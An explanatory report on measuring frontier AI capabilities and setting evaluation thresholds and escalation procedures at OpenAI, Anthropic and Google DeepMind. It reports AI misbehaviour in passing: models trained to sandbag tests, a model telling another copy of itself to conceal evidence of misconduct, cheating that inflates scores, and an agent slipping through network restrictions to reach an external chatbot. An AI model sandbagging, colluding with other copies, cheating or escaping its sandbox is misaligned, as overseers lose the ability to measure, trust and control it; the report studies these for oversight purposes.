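Sandbagging can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell them from the honest ones. Further training on the tasks restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for estimating capability, because the higher score is the better estimate in both cases.

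The models in that experiment underperformed because people had trained them to. It is harder to establish whether a model would do so on its own in an important test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models show much less of this behaviour, they may have improved or may have learned to hide it. METR believes that ordinary tests before release cannot show which is true, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

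### What a high score and a low score prove

A model cannot easily pass a difficult test by accident, so a high score is good evidence that it has the capability. A low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

An example with invented figures shows how unequal the two kinds of evidence are. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new model can carry out a certain attack. In a careful test, a capable model succeeds 95 per cent of the time and an incapable one 2 per cent of the time, by luck. Weak elicitation lowers the capable model's success rate to 60 per cent, and leaked answers raise the incapable model's to 30 per cent.

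| Kind of test | Chance that the model is capable if it succeeds | Chance that it is capable if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 5% |
| Weak elicitation | 97% | 29% |
| Leaked answers | 76% | 7% |

Weak elicitation barely changes what a model's success on a test means, but it makes a failure much less reassuring. A chief executive who treated a failure under weak elicitation like one under strong elicitation would accept almost six times the risk she thought she had. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, has the same effect and may be worse, because more capable models may be better at it.

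Leaked answers and undetected cheating mainly make a high score less reliable. After a high score, the team should therefore look for leaks, loopholes and faulty scoring, as the engineer in the invented company did when she found the write-ups online. After a low score, it should ask what a determined attacker would have tried that the testers did not. Teams that want to release a model will be keener to question high scores than low ones, which is one reason why the Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it.

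### Test tasks and ordinary work

A sound test score can still be a poor guide to how a model performs outside the test. Witkin lists differences between the test tasks and real work that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, the agent works without other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes seldom set it back much. METR adds that none of its tasks involves a conversation with a person, so nobody can say whether a model with a three-year time horizon could finish a three-year project alone or would need a manager.

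These differences mostly make models look better at ordinary work than they are. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Training makes the problem worse. Companies can use any task that a computer can grade for reinforcement learning, so models get far more practice on work that resembles the tests than on work that doesn't.

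Time horizons also vary by field. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly. Even within software, the time a task takes a human does not always predict how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success rate, and METR's author does not know why.

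The gap between test results and real-world performance is probably smaller for cyberattacks than for office work, because an intruder gets quick feedback, much as an agent does in a test, though a real intruder also has to avoid setting off alarms. Executives should therefore be cautious about treating a model's poor performance at office work as evidence that it couldn't break into a bank.

The most direct remedy is to test models on tasks from the company's own recent work, including vague and unfinished ones, and have staff judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. This is slow, but a small sample each quarter would show how much the benchmark scores overstate what staff can use.

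### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public measurements leave out the strongest models. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, but Anthropic had three stronger internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The oldest had been finished for about four months when METR published its findings about the company on 5 November.

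Leaving out the latest internal models makes the field look less advanced than it is and can hide a change in how fast it is advancing. thezvi reports that including them raised the estimated rate of improvement in Anthropic's models from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

A company knows its own unreleased models but not its rivals', so an executive who follows public charts will tend to overestimate her company's lead. Giving outside evaluators access to internal models reduces this error for everyone. Early in 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It considers assessing a whole company periodically much more promising than assessing each model at release.

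### Single results, trends and agreement between indicators

A single result is safest to read as a bound. If the interval for the early Mythos Preview is right, the model could complete at least half of the suite's 8.5-hour tasks, and an executive deciding whether to let agents do such work should plan on 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval. Decisions about safeguards should use the top, 55 hours, because the danger is that the model is better than expected. If elicitation was weak, even 55 hours may be too low.

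A trend is more reliable than any single point on it. METR points out that the growth rate is little affected by whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's new suite. This is close to the four months usually quoted for the old suite, even though the new one has longer tasks.

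The slope will be wrong if the error grows over time. Naam argues that this is happening in companies' own research, because the tasks that agents completed at OpenAI grew longer much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. A trend also becomes less reliable the further anyone extends it. In one well-known forecasting model, changing one assumption about how growth will speed up moves the arrival of AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. That assumption matters much less for planning a few months ahead.

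Agreement between several indicators is the strongest evidence if they can't all be wrong for the same reason. If two alarms each go off wrongly 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only 4 per cent of the time. If the same leaked tasks trigger both, the figure stays at 20 per cent. The time horizon, SWE-bench and a capabilities index all depend heavily on tasks that computers mark, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A rise in the time horizon is much more convincing if experts also find the model's work more useful and the company needs less compute to reach the same performance.

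## Setting a threshold early enough to act on

Even a reliable measurement cannot serve as an alarm until the company decides which value calls for action. Safety frameworks describe most dangers in words, so someone has to translate those descriptions into test scores. They also have to set the threshold low enough that the company still has time to respond when a model reaches it.

### From a description to a number

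OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that it picks in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores above an indicative threshold, OpenAI also considers the other evidence, including how sound the test was, and may order a deeper study. If the model scores below it, the company may conclude that the model lacks the capability and do nothing more. Setting an indicative threshold too high is therefore worse than setting it too low.

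METR's template for smaller developers has a similar device. The company publishes early warning thresholds, and if a model scores below them, the company is confident that the model has not reached a hazardous capability. In its comparison of the frameworks, METR quotes Microsoft's preference for qualitative thresholds, which are more flexible while people are still learning how to assess the risks. xAI and Magic, by contrast, rely heavily on benchmark scores. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is useful because the company always has a further threshold to watch for.

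The most systematic way to choose a threshold comes from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk the company commits not to exceed. One example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then breaks the scenario into steps and asks experts how much a model would have to contribute at each step. For instance, the experts might work out which hacking tasks a model must be able to do before a criminal gang becomes 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. Those tasks become a benchmark, and the score on it is a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the risk.

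Each key risk indicator is paired with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. It might be the number of times a month that users trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the company must maintain "security level 3", which is meant to stop most criminals and disloyal employees from stealing the model's weights. This would keep the chance of more than $500 million of damage below 1 per cent a year.

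Choosing any two of the score, the safeguard and the tolerated risk determines the third. A company with weaker security would have to accept a lower score or a higher risk. Campos and colleagues observe that companies have few safeguards against the worst harms, so the model's capability is often the only thing they can adjust. If the company cannot meet the control threshold, it has to pause development.

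They also concede that nobody can yet link scores to damage with much confidence. Pairing each alert with a planned response is still worthwhile, because otherwise executives have to work out the response under pressure. Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, when they still have time to build strong security and aren't yet committed to a launch date.

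### How far below the capability threshold

The safeguards have to be working by the time a model reaches the capability threshold. If the company needs *L* days to test the model, make a decision and build the safeguards, the alert has to go off at least *L* days earlier. An indicator that doubles every *D* days grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time. Dividing the capability threshold, *T*, by this factor gives the alert threshold, *A*:

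A = T × 2^(−L/D)

In this example, the indicator is the 50 per cent time horizon. The assumed values are 160 hours, or four working weeks, for *T* and 300 days for *L*, made up of 20 days for testing, 10 for the decision and 270 for the safeguards. The alert threshold then depends on how fast the horizon doubles.

| Doubling time (D) | Doublings in 300 days | Alert threshold (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.4 | about 15 hours |
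| 122 days | 2.5 | about 29 hours |
| 207 days | 1.4 | about 59 hours |

Researchers have published estimates close to all three doubling times, so a company could defend an alert threshold anywhere from 15 to 59 hours. If it assumes a doubling time of 207 days and the true figure is 89, the horizon goes from 59 to 160 hours in about 129 days, and the safeguards are 171 days late. The company cannot recover that time. If it assumes 89 days and the true figure is 207, it gets almost 700 days' notice and starts work about 400 days sooner than it had to. This wastes money, but the company can slow the work down once it sees that progress is slower than it feared.

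A model can also pass the alert threshold the day after a test. A company that measures every 90 days should therefore add 90 days to *L*. With a doubling time of 122 days, this lowers the alert threshold from 29 hours to about 17.

Anthropic's first policy used a fixed margin of a factor of six in effective compute. The 29-hour alert has a similar margin of 5.5. But a fixed margin gives less notice when progress speeds up. A sixfold rise takes 315 days if the quantity doubles every 122 days, and 230 days if it doubles every 89. The company therefore has to recalculate the alert threshold whenever its estimate of *D* changes.

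The formula also assumes that *D* stays the same after the alert, which is least likely to be true when the danger is automated AI research. If the doubling time halves 100 days after the alert, the other 200 days of expected notice shrink to 100. A company that monitors this danger should probably use a doubling time shorter than any it has observed.

The test must also measure the indicator reliably around the alert threshold. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so a company using it could not tell with any confidence whether a model had passed 29 or 59 hours. The interval for the early Claude Mythos Preview reached 55 hours, so a company that compared the top of the interval with its alert threshold would have acted if the threshold was 15 or 29 hours, but not 59.

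Some indicators rise steadily instead of doubling. If a capabilities index gains 15 points a year, a company that wants 300 days of notice needs to set its alert about 12 points below the capability threshold. Percentage scores are harder to handle because they usually rise quickly in the middle of their range and slowly near the top. For these, the company can fit a curve to earlier models' scores and read off the score 300 days before the curve reaches the threshold.

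### When a result is uncertain

Even with a well-placed alert, the company seldom knows whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, but it can work out how sure it needs to be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed. Let *C* be what the company loses by acting if the model has not crossed. Let *M* be the loss the company avoids by acting in time if the model has crossed, minus what it loses by acting.

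On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C in needless effort, and failing to act costs p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + M)

The company should act once the probability exceeds 50 per cent if *M* equals *C*, 10 per cent if *M* is nine times *C*, and 1 per cent if *M* is 99 times *C*.

In the previous section's invented example, a model that failed a careful test still had a 5 per cent chance of being capable, while a model that failed under weak elicitation had a 29 per cent chance. If the trigger is a 10 per cent chance of being capable, the company can carry on after the careful test but has to act after the weakly elicited one.

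Each response has its own *C*, so the company needs more than one trigger. Suppose timely action would avoid a loss of $1 billion. Restricting the model to the test team costs $10 million, which leaves *M* at $990 million, so the restriction is justified once the probability reaches 1 per cent. Delaying the launch costs $100 million and is justified at 10 per cent, and stopping training costs $300 million and is justified at 30 per cent. These thresholds assume that each response would avoid the whole loss. If restricting access avoids only a tenth of it, the trigger for that response rises to 10 per cent.

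The company can also test further, which is worthwhile if the result could change the decision and there is enough time. If the safeguards need 30 days and the company has 300, it can finish a two-week study first. If it has only 30 days, it is better to start on the safeguards and run the study at the same time.

#### Who estimates the costs

The company can estimate *C* from its own compute bills and expected sales. If new monitoring adds 20 per cent to compute costs, as Constantin reported for OpenAI, a company that spends $1 billion a year on compute for the affected work would pay another $200 million a year. *M* is much harder to estimate, because the harm may never have happened before and would mostly fall on people outside the company.

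OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose the harm would amount to $200 billion, a model without safeguards would have a 5 per cent chance of causing it, and safeguards would prevent 90 per cent of that risk. Acting in time then avoids an expected loss of $9 billion. If acting costs $1 billion, *M* is $8 billion and the trigger is about 11 per cent. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, acting would save it $0.9 billion, less than the cost. A company that considered only its own interests would then not act even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

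For this reason, a company should not estimate *M* alone. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerated risk through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. The agency allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Until a regulator does this for AI, they want developers to consult the public and publish their tolerance. Publishing *C* and *M* would also let outsiders object to the estimates before a model came near the threshold.

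#### The cost of false alarms

A low trigger produces many false alarms. If each alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being right, about nine out of ten will be wrong even when the company follows the rule perfectly. Executives who have dealt with nine false alarms may take the next one less seriously. Suppose their half-hearted response avoids only half as much loss, while *C* stays the same. If the avoided loss falls from ten times *C* to five times, *M* falls from nine times *C* to four times, and the trigger rises from 10 to 20 per cent. *C* should therefore include the damage that false alarms do to the usefulness of the alarm system.

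One remedy is to keep the first response small, such as a short outside test or a week of tighter access. Another is to attach a probability to every alarm and later check how often the alarms were right. This takes a long time. If ten alarms each have a 10 per cent chance of being right, there is a 35 per cent chance that none will be, so ten false alarms would be little evidence that the testers were exaggerating. The company also has to judge an alarm by whether the model turned out to have the capability, not by whether harm occurred, because a correct alarm will look false if good safeguards prevented the harm.

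### Three burdens of proof

Companies rarely publish a probability at which they will act. Instead, they state what someone must establish first, and their wording falls into three groups.

Under the most demanding standard, the company acts only when the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Amazon's framework, for example, promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" a crossing. If that means 95 per cent certainty, the decision rule supports this standard only when *C* is 19 times *M*, which hardly anyone would claim about a biological weapon. This standard also rewards a company for testing badly, because weak tests can't show that a model has crossed the threshold.

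A stricter policy is to act whenever the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's template works this way, and so did Anthropic's policy in 2025, which required stronger protections for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. If a company considers a capability ruled out when its probability falls to 5 per cent, it implicitly puts *M* at 19 times *C*. The stricter policy also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, because it must act unless a good test rules out a crossing.

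A company can act earliest if it relies on a forecast, before any model has the capability. In its framework, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. But the company can only forecast dangers that it still measures. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticised OpenAI for no longer tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025, arguing that the company needs to evaluate risks long before they become problems.

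#### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Both companies have acted without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which are meant mainly to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out the need for stronger safeguards, and it reserved the right to remove these if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

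Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun implementing the protections because it expected that models in the near future might require them, although the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not. The work was extensive and included more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

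Anthropic also added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. They use a moderate amount of extra compute and sometimes block harmless questions, but these drawbacks were small enough for Anthropic to accept on the basis of an uncertain result. If Anthropic had waited for the tests on Opus 4 before starting, it would have had to either delay the model for months or release it without the protections.

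OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. An OpenAI employee said publicly that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended this kind of precaution to the rest of the industry.

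One reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that has reached a safety level differs from one that the company only treats as if it had. Users get the same protections either way. But the second decision is provisional, so it is easier to reverse, and the company does not have to say its model is dangerous. Both differences make it easier to act early, but also easier to withdraw the protections without much explanation. A company could prevent this by stating in advance which test results would justify removing them.

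A precaution can also become permanent. OpenAI used almost the same words about the reasoning version of GPT-5 as it had about ChatGPT agent. As models improve, ruling out a capability becomes harder, so a rule that applies whenever a capability can't be ruled out will eventually apply to every new model. That is acceptable, and perhaps desirable, if the rule requires filters and better security. But a rule that required the company to stop development would in effect become a permanent ban, and the company would be under great pressure to abandon it.

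It therefore makes sense to vary the evidence required with the response. A forecast is enough to start building safeguards, and a failure to rule out the capability is enough to switch them on. Requiring stronger evidence may be reasonable before a long halt, provided that the model stays under tight control in the meantime. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out a critical cyber capability, and three weeks later its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

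### The dispute over OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

A threshold for AI that improves AI is much harder to place, because the danger is the speed of progress. OpenAI's framework has two levels for this capability. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A model at that level needs stronger security.

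OpenAI defines the Critical level as fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The leading indicator is an agent that works as a "superhuman research-scientist". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. The lagging indicator counts only if the company sustains this speed for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

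*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, argued that both indicators come too late. It said that an agent better than the best human scientists is already dangerous. For the lagging indicator, the post takes "several months" to mean six. Six months at five times the 2024 pace equals 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the post rounds up to about three years. If time horizons doubled every 143 days in 2024, as Kwa and colleagues estimated, 30 months at that rate would make them more than 80 times longer.

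Requiring the speed-up to last guards against reacting to a single quick release that might be luck, but each month spent ruling out a false alarm allows as much progress as five months did at the old rate. A company could avoid much of that progress by restricting its use of the model after the first fast release and deciding later whether to halt. Anthropic set its threshold at a twofold acceleration, which a company would reach much sooner.

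OpenAI's High level is some evidence against the criticism that thresholds are set too late. It serves as an alert threshold, since its stated purpose is to ensure that the large investments needed for the Critical level are well under way by the time models reach it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, judged that the High level was not set too high and that models below it were not frightening in this respect. The same review noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities, and an early alert helps only if someone uses the time to work out that response.

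The objection about measurement is stronger. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or give a number for "several months". There is also no test for a superhuman research scientist. The forum post adds that a fivefold acceleration might fall within the measurement error, citing an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training methods become more efficient. That is probably an overstatement, because the range is only about threefold, so this measure should detect a fivefold change, though it might miss a twofold one. The post is right that companies measure the gains from later stages of training even less precisely.

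The post also criticised the fact that OpenAI would be judging itself. In the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator, whereas three organisations had tested the model's cyber capabilities. This has improved a little since then, as METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether the model would enable fully automated research, though METR relied partly on scores from OpenAI. The post also objected that OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

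#### A time-horizon trigger

The post proposes instead that OpenAI halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. It estimates that a good researcher working without AI needs that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. One commenter wanted an immediate pause. The author agreed that this would be ideal, but thought that a future threshold was politically easier to accept.

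A number like this is easier to check than "superhuman", but it still needs a definition. The post estimated that models would reach two months in roughly two years, at a doubling time of 3.5 months. METR counts working time, so two months is about 334 hours. Starting from 16 hours, a model would reach that in about 15 months. It would take about 23 months, close to the post's estimate, only if two months included every hour of the day and night.

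The proposal also has the weaknesses of the time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating, so a decision to halt the company's development could depend on a scoring rule. Performance on long coding tasks is also weak evidence of research judgement, which may be what keeps people in charge of AI research. A two-month horizon would be a good reason for an urgent outside study and strict limits on internal use. But it would be easy to attack as the sole reason for a halt, and a company that disagreed with the measurement would have an excuse to ignore it.

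A halt at two months would also need an earlier alert. With *T* at 334 hours, *L* at 300 days and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the formula sets that alert at just under 50 hours.

#### OpenAI's later proposals

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the post directly. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording of the threshold may change. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different approach to measurement, in which developers would agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

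Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. To pass a threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether the developer could still monitor what its models were doing. In risk management terms, perplexity would be the key risk indicator and the quality of monitoring would be the key control indicator.

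The proposal answers part of the criticism, since perplexity is a number that a company can track during training, well before a model speeds up anyone's research. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But perplexity is a poor choice for the only trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledged that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could make a model much better at research by training it to reason, and its perplexity might barely change. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company has not said how anyone would enforce the limits.

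### Triggers for incidents

Incidents need thresholds too, and these can be tested on real cases. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm was and whether it could spread across borders. Some events, such as the theft of model weights, warrant immediate escalation, even before any harm is confirmed.

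The researchers checked each incident against the criteria in order, then changed details to see what would alter the result. Five incidents led to escalation, which here meant international coordination. Two led to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They were less reliable for near misses and for harm that builds up from many small cases.

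Ten cases are too few to give an error rate, and the researchers were testing criteria they had designed themselves. Some results also depended on judgement, since two of the escalated incidents did not reach the required severity in any single category on a strict reading of the scale. Still, the study identifies four ways incident rules miss things, and three of them apply to capability monitoring almost unchanged.

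The simplest threshold is confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if they lead to death, injury or property damage. By then the developer has usually lost track of the weights. The World Health Organization's rules are stricter about smallpox and require notification of a single case. A company could likewise require notification whenever a model escapes from its test environment.

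Another mistake is to judge every case separately. People used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised fake images at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. This looked far more serious as one incident than as thousands of minor ones. European rules already require banks to assess computer failures with the same cause together. An AI company could do the same with test results. Four indicators just below their alert thresholds may together deserve escalation, especially if they come from different kinds of test.

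Some rules also use terms that nobody can measure, such as "serious harm to a person's health". California's SB 53 uses numbers instead, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but moderate-sized incidents fall below them. The European banking rules use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and a disruption of more than 24 hours. A capability framework with only one very high threshold has the same gap as SB 53.

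The remaining problem is how to set a threshold for a harm that is always present. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this triggers escalation, it does so every week and people stop paying attention, but if it doesn't, the company ignores a serious harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest establishing a normal rate, as banks do for fraud, and escalating when the rate rises unusually far above it.

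Once a company's models have reached the level that triggers a capability alert, every later model will trigger it too. The company then needs a new alert at a higher level, or one that responds to an unexpected change in the rate of progress.

The three incidents that led to no action show that the right criteria depend on what the rules are for. In one, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because AI had not caused the attack. That exclusion may be right for a system meant to coordinate governments, but a company's own rules should require that such a warning reach someone with the authority to act on it.

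## Who is told and who decides inside the company

An alert is of little use if it stays with the team that ran the test. The team has to write up the result, someone else should check the team's reasoning, and a person with authority over training and release has to decide what happens next. It also helps if another body can object to the decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all assigned most of these jobs in their written policies. They differ mainly in who can object and how soon anyone has to act.

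### OpenAI: from the report to the board

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires two reports, both of which go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The Capabilities Report contains the results of the automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the protections against each, the evidence that these protections work, and the remaining risk.

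After reading the first report, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study. After reading the second, it can recommend the release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

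The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the advisory group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". This makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model, but the rule also applies to releases, so the chief executive could approve one before the group has finished its review.

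The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision. If the committee hears only after a model is released, the board can cut off access to the model but cannot undo what users have already done with it.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. This lets an engineer who thinks an executive has ignored a warning check what the group advised. Employees can also report suspected violations of the framework.

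In 2023 OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of writing monthly reports, but the 2025 framework does not specify who writes them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. Whichever account is right, the chief executive needs to know which manager is answerable for the evidence, but the framework does not identify that manager.

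### OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews

The two reports mainly concern releases, but a model can do harm long before release. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described reviews at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

A model's move into internal deployment may be the most important one for an executive to watch. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), 日本時事新聞's report on OpenAI's announcement, a model at that stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI considers the move a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning.

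OpenAI says its decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the board's committee may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group sees. Unless OpenAI has a stricter, unpublished rule, the people who want to use a model internally could approve that use themselves.

The group has the final say on one matter, the disclosure of incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose one, and if people disagree about whether to publish, the group decides. It has less power over model releases.

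OpenAI has also shortened the time between a decision to stop and the stop itself. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A newer system called Control Room halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. In a case like September's, almost all the remaining delay would come from people deciding whether to give the order.

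### A replacement that has not yet appeared

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which Axios reported in August, may soon change these procedures. The posts dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page did not include a new version.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity while the 2025 framework still applied, so its executives had to handle the first Critical model under the old rules.

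A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers part of the gap. Written to meet Californian and European law, it gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of these risks for European purposes. It also requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid. Such a record would be useful at any company. For example, if executives accept a risk because a model cannot work unaided for more than a day, the testing team knows from the record to go back to them when a model can.

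### Anthropic: a named officer and an outside trust

Anthropic gives part of the decision to a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, a capability report went to this officer and the chief executive. Together they decided whether the model was below the relevant threshold and whether Anthropic could release it. Before going ahead, they had to send the decision and the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

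The board and the Trust therefore heard about a decision before it took effect, which OpenAI does not promise its own board. Neither had to consent, although the board could presumably have intervened through its ordinary power over the chief executive. Changes to the policy itself needed the board's approval, after it consulted the Trust.

The officer's position was less independent. The same person approved decisions, interpreted the policy and received staff complaints that the company had broken it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He could judge the technical evidence better than most compliance staff, but he also helped lead the research that an adverse finding would slow.

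Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, is built around a risk report that covers the company's models together. This gives executives a better view of the combined risk. But the report comes out only every three to six months, so they need another way to learn of a sudden jump in capability. The policy allows 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model, but the chief executive needs to hear about the risk within days.

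### Google DeepMind: councils that approve a plan

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs early warning evaluations to check whether a model is approaching one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, bring in outside experts if they need them, and draw up a response plan.

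In the February 2025 version, the plan then goes to one or more internal bodies for approval. The framework's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The councils' approval carries more weight than the advice of OpenAI's group, at least on paper. However, the company can choose which council to ask, and that version does not name an individual who decides if the councils disagree or describe a role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

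Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. In September 2025 it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for AI research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk report; a capability report for each model until February 2026 | Response plan after an alert; safety case before release |
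| Review | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
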